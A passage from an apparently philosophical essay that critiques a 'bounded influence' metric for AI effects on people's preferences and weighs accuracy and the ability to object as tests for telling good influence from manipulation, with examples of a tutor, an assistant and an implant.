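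Bounded influence depends almost entirely on the baseline. The formula adds up, over every step, the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, and limits the total. If the baseline is no intervention, a tutor who makes a pupil one unit fonder of mathematics for 200 steps adds 200 units to the total, while a five-unit craze that lasts ten steps adds only 50. The rule therefore penalizes the lasting change that education aims for. Kanwal and Tran also describe a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance at any one step. They suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor, which solves the problem for mathematics. But whoever chooses that baseline has already decided what good teaching looks like, and a propagandist could pass if compared with another propagandist.

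Accuracy and the ability to object are the most useful criteria for telling good influence from manipulation. A good tutor corrects her pupil's errors and leaves him better able to argue with her, and manipulators commonly do neither. The criteria also fit ordinary judgements about Alice. Many people would call it support if her assistant told her the risks, explained that it was trying to ease her worry, and stopped when she asked.

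A change can meet both criteria and still be bad for the person according to some theories of wellbeing. Suppose the novelist learns everything relevant about an implant, asks for it, keeps control of the switch and is content to leave it on. She believes nothing false and can object whenever she likes. A hedonist would approve, and someone who puts consent first would not interfere. An objective-list theorist would say that she has made a mistake, and a preference theorist would first have to decide whether her old wish to finish the book still counts.
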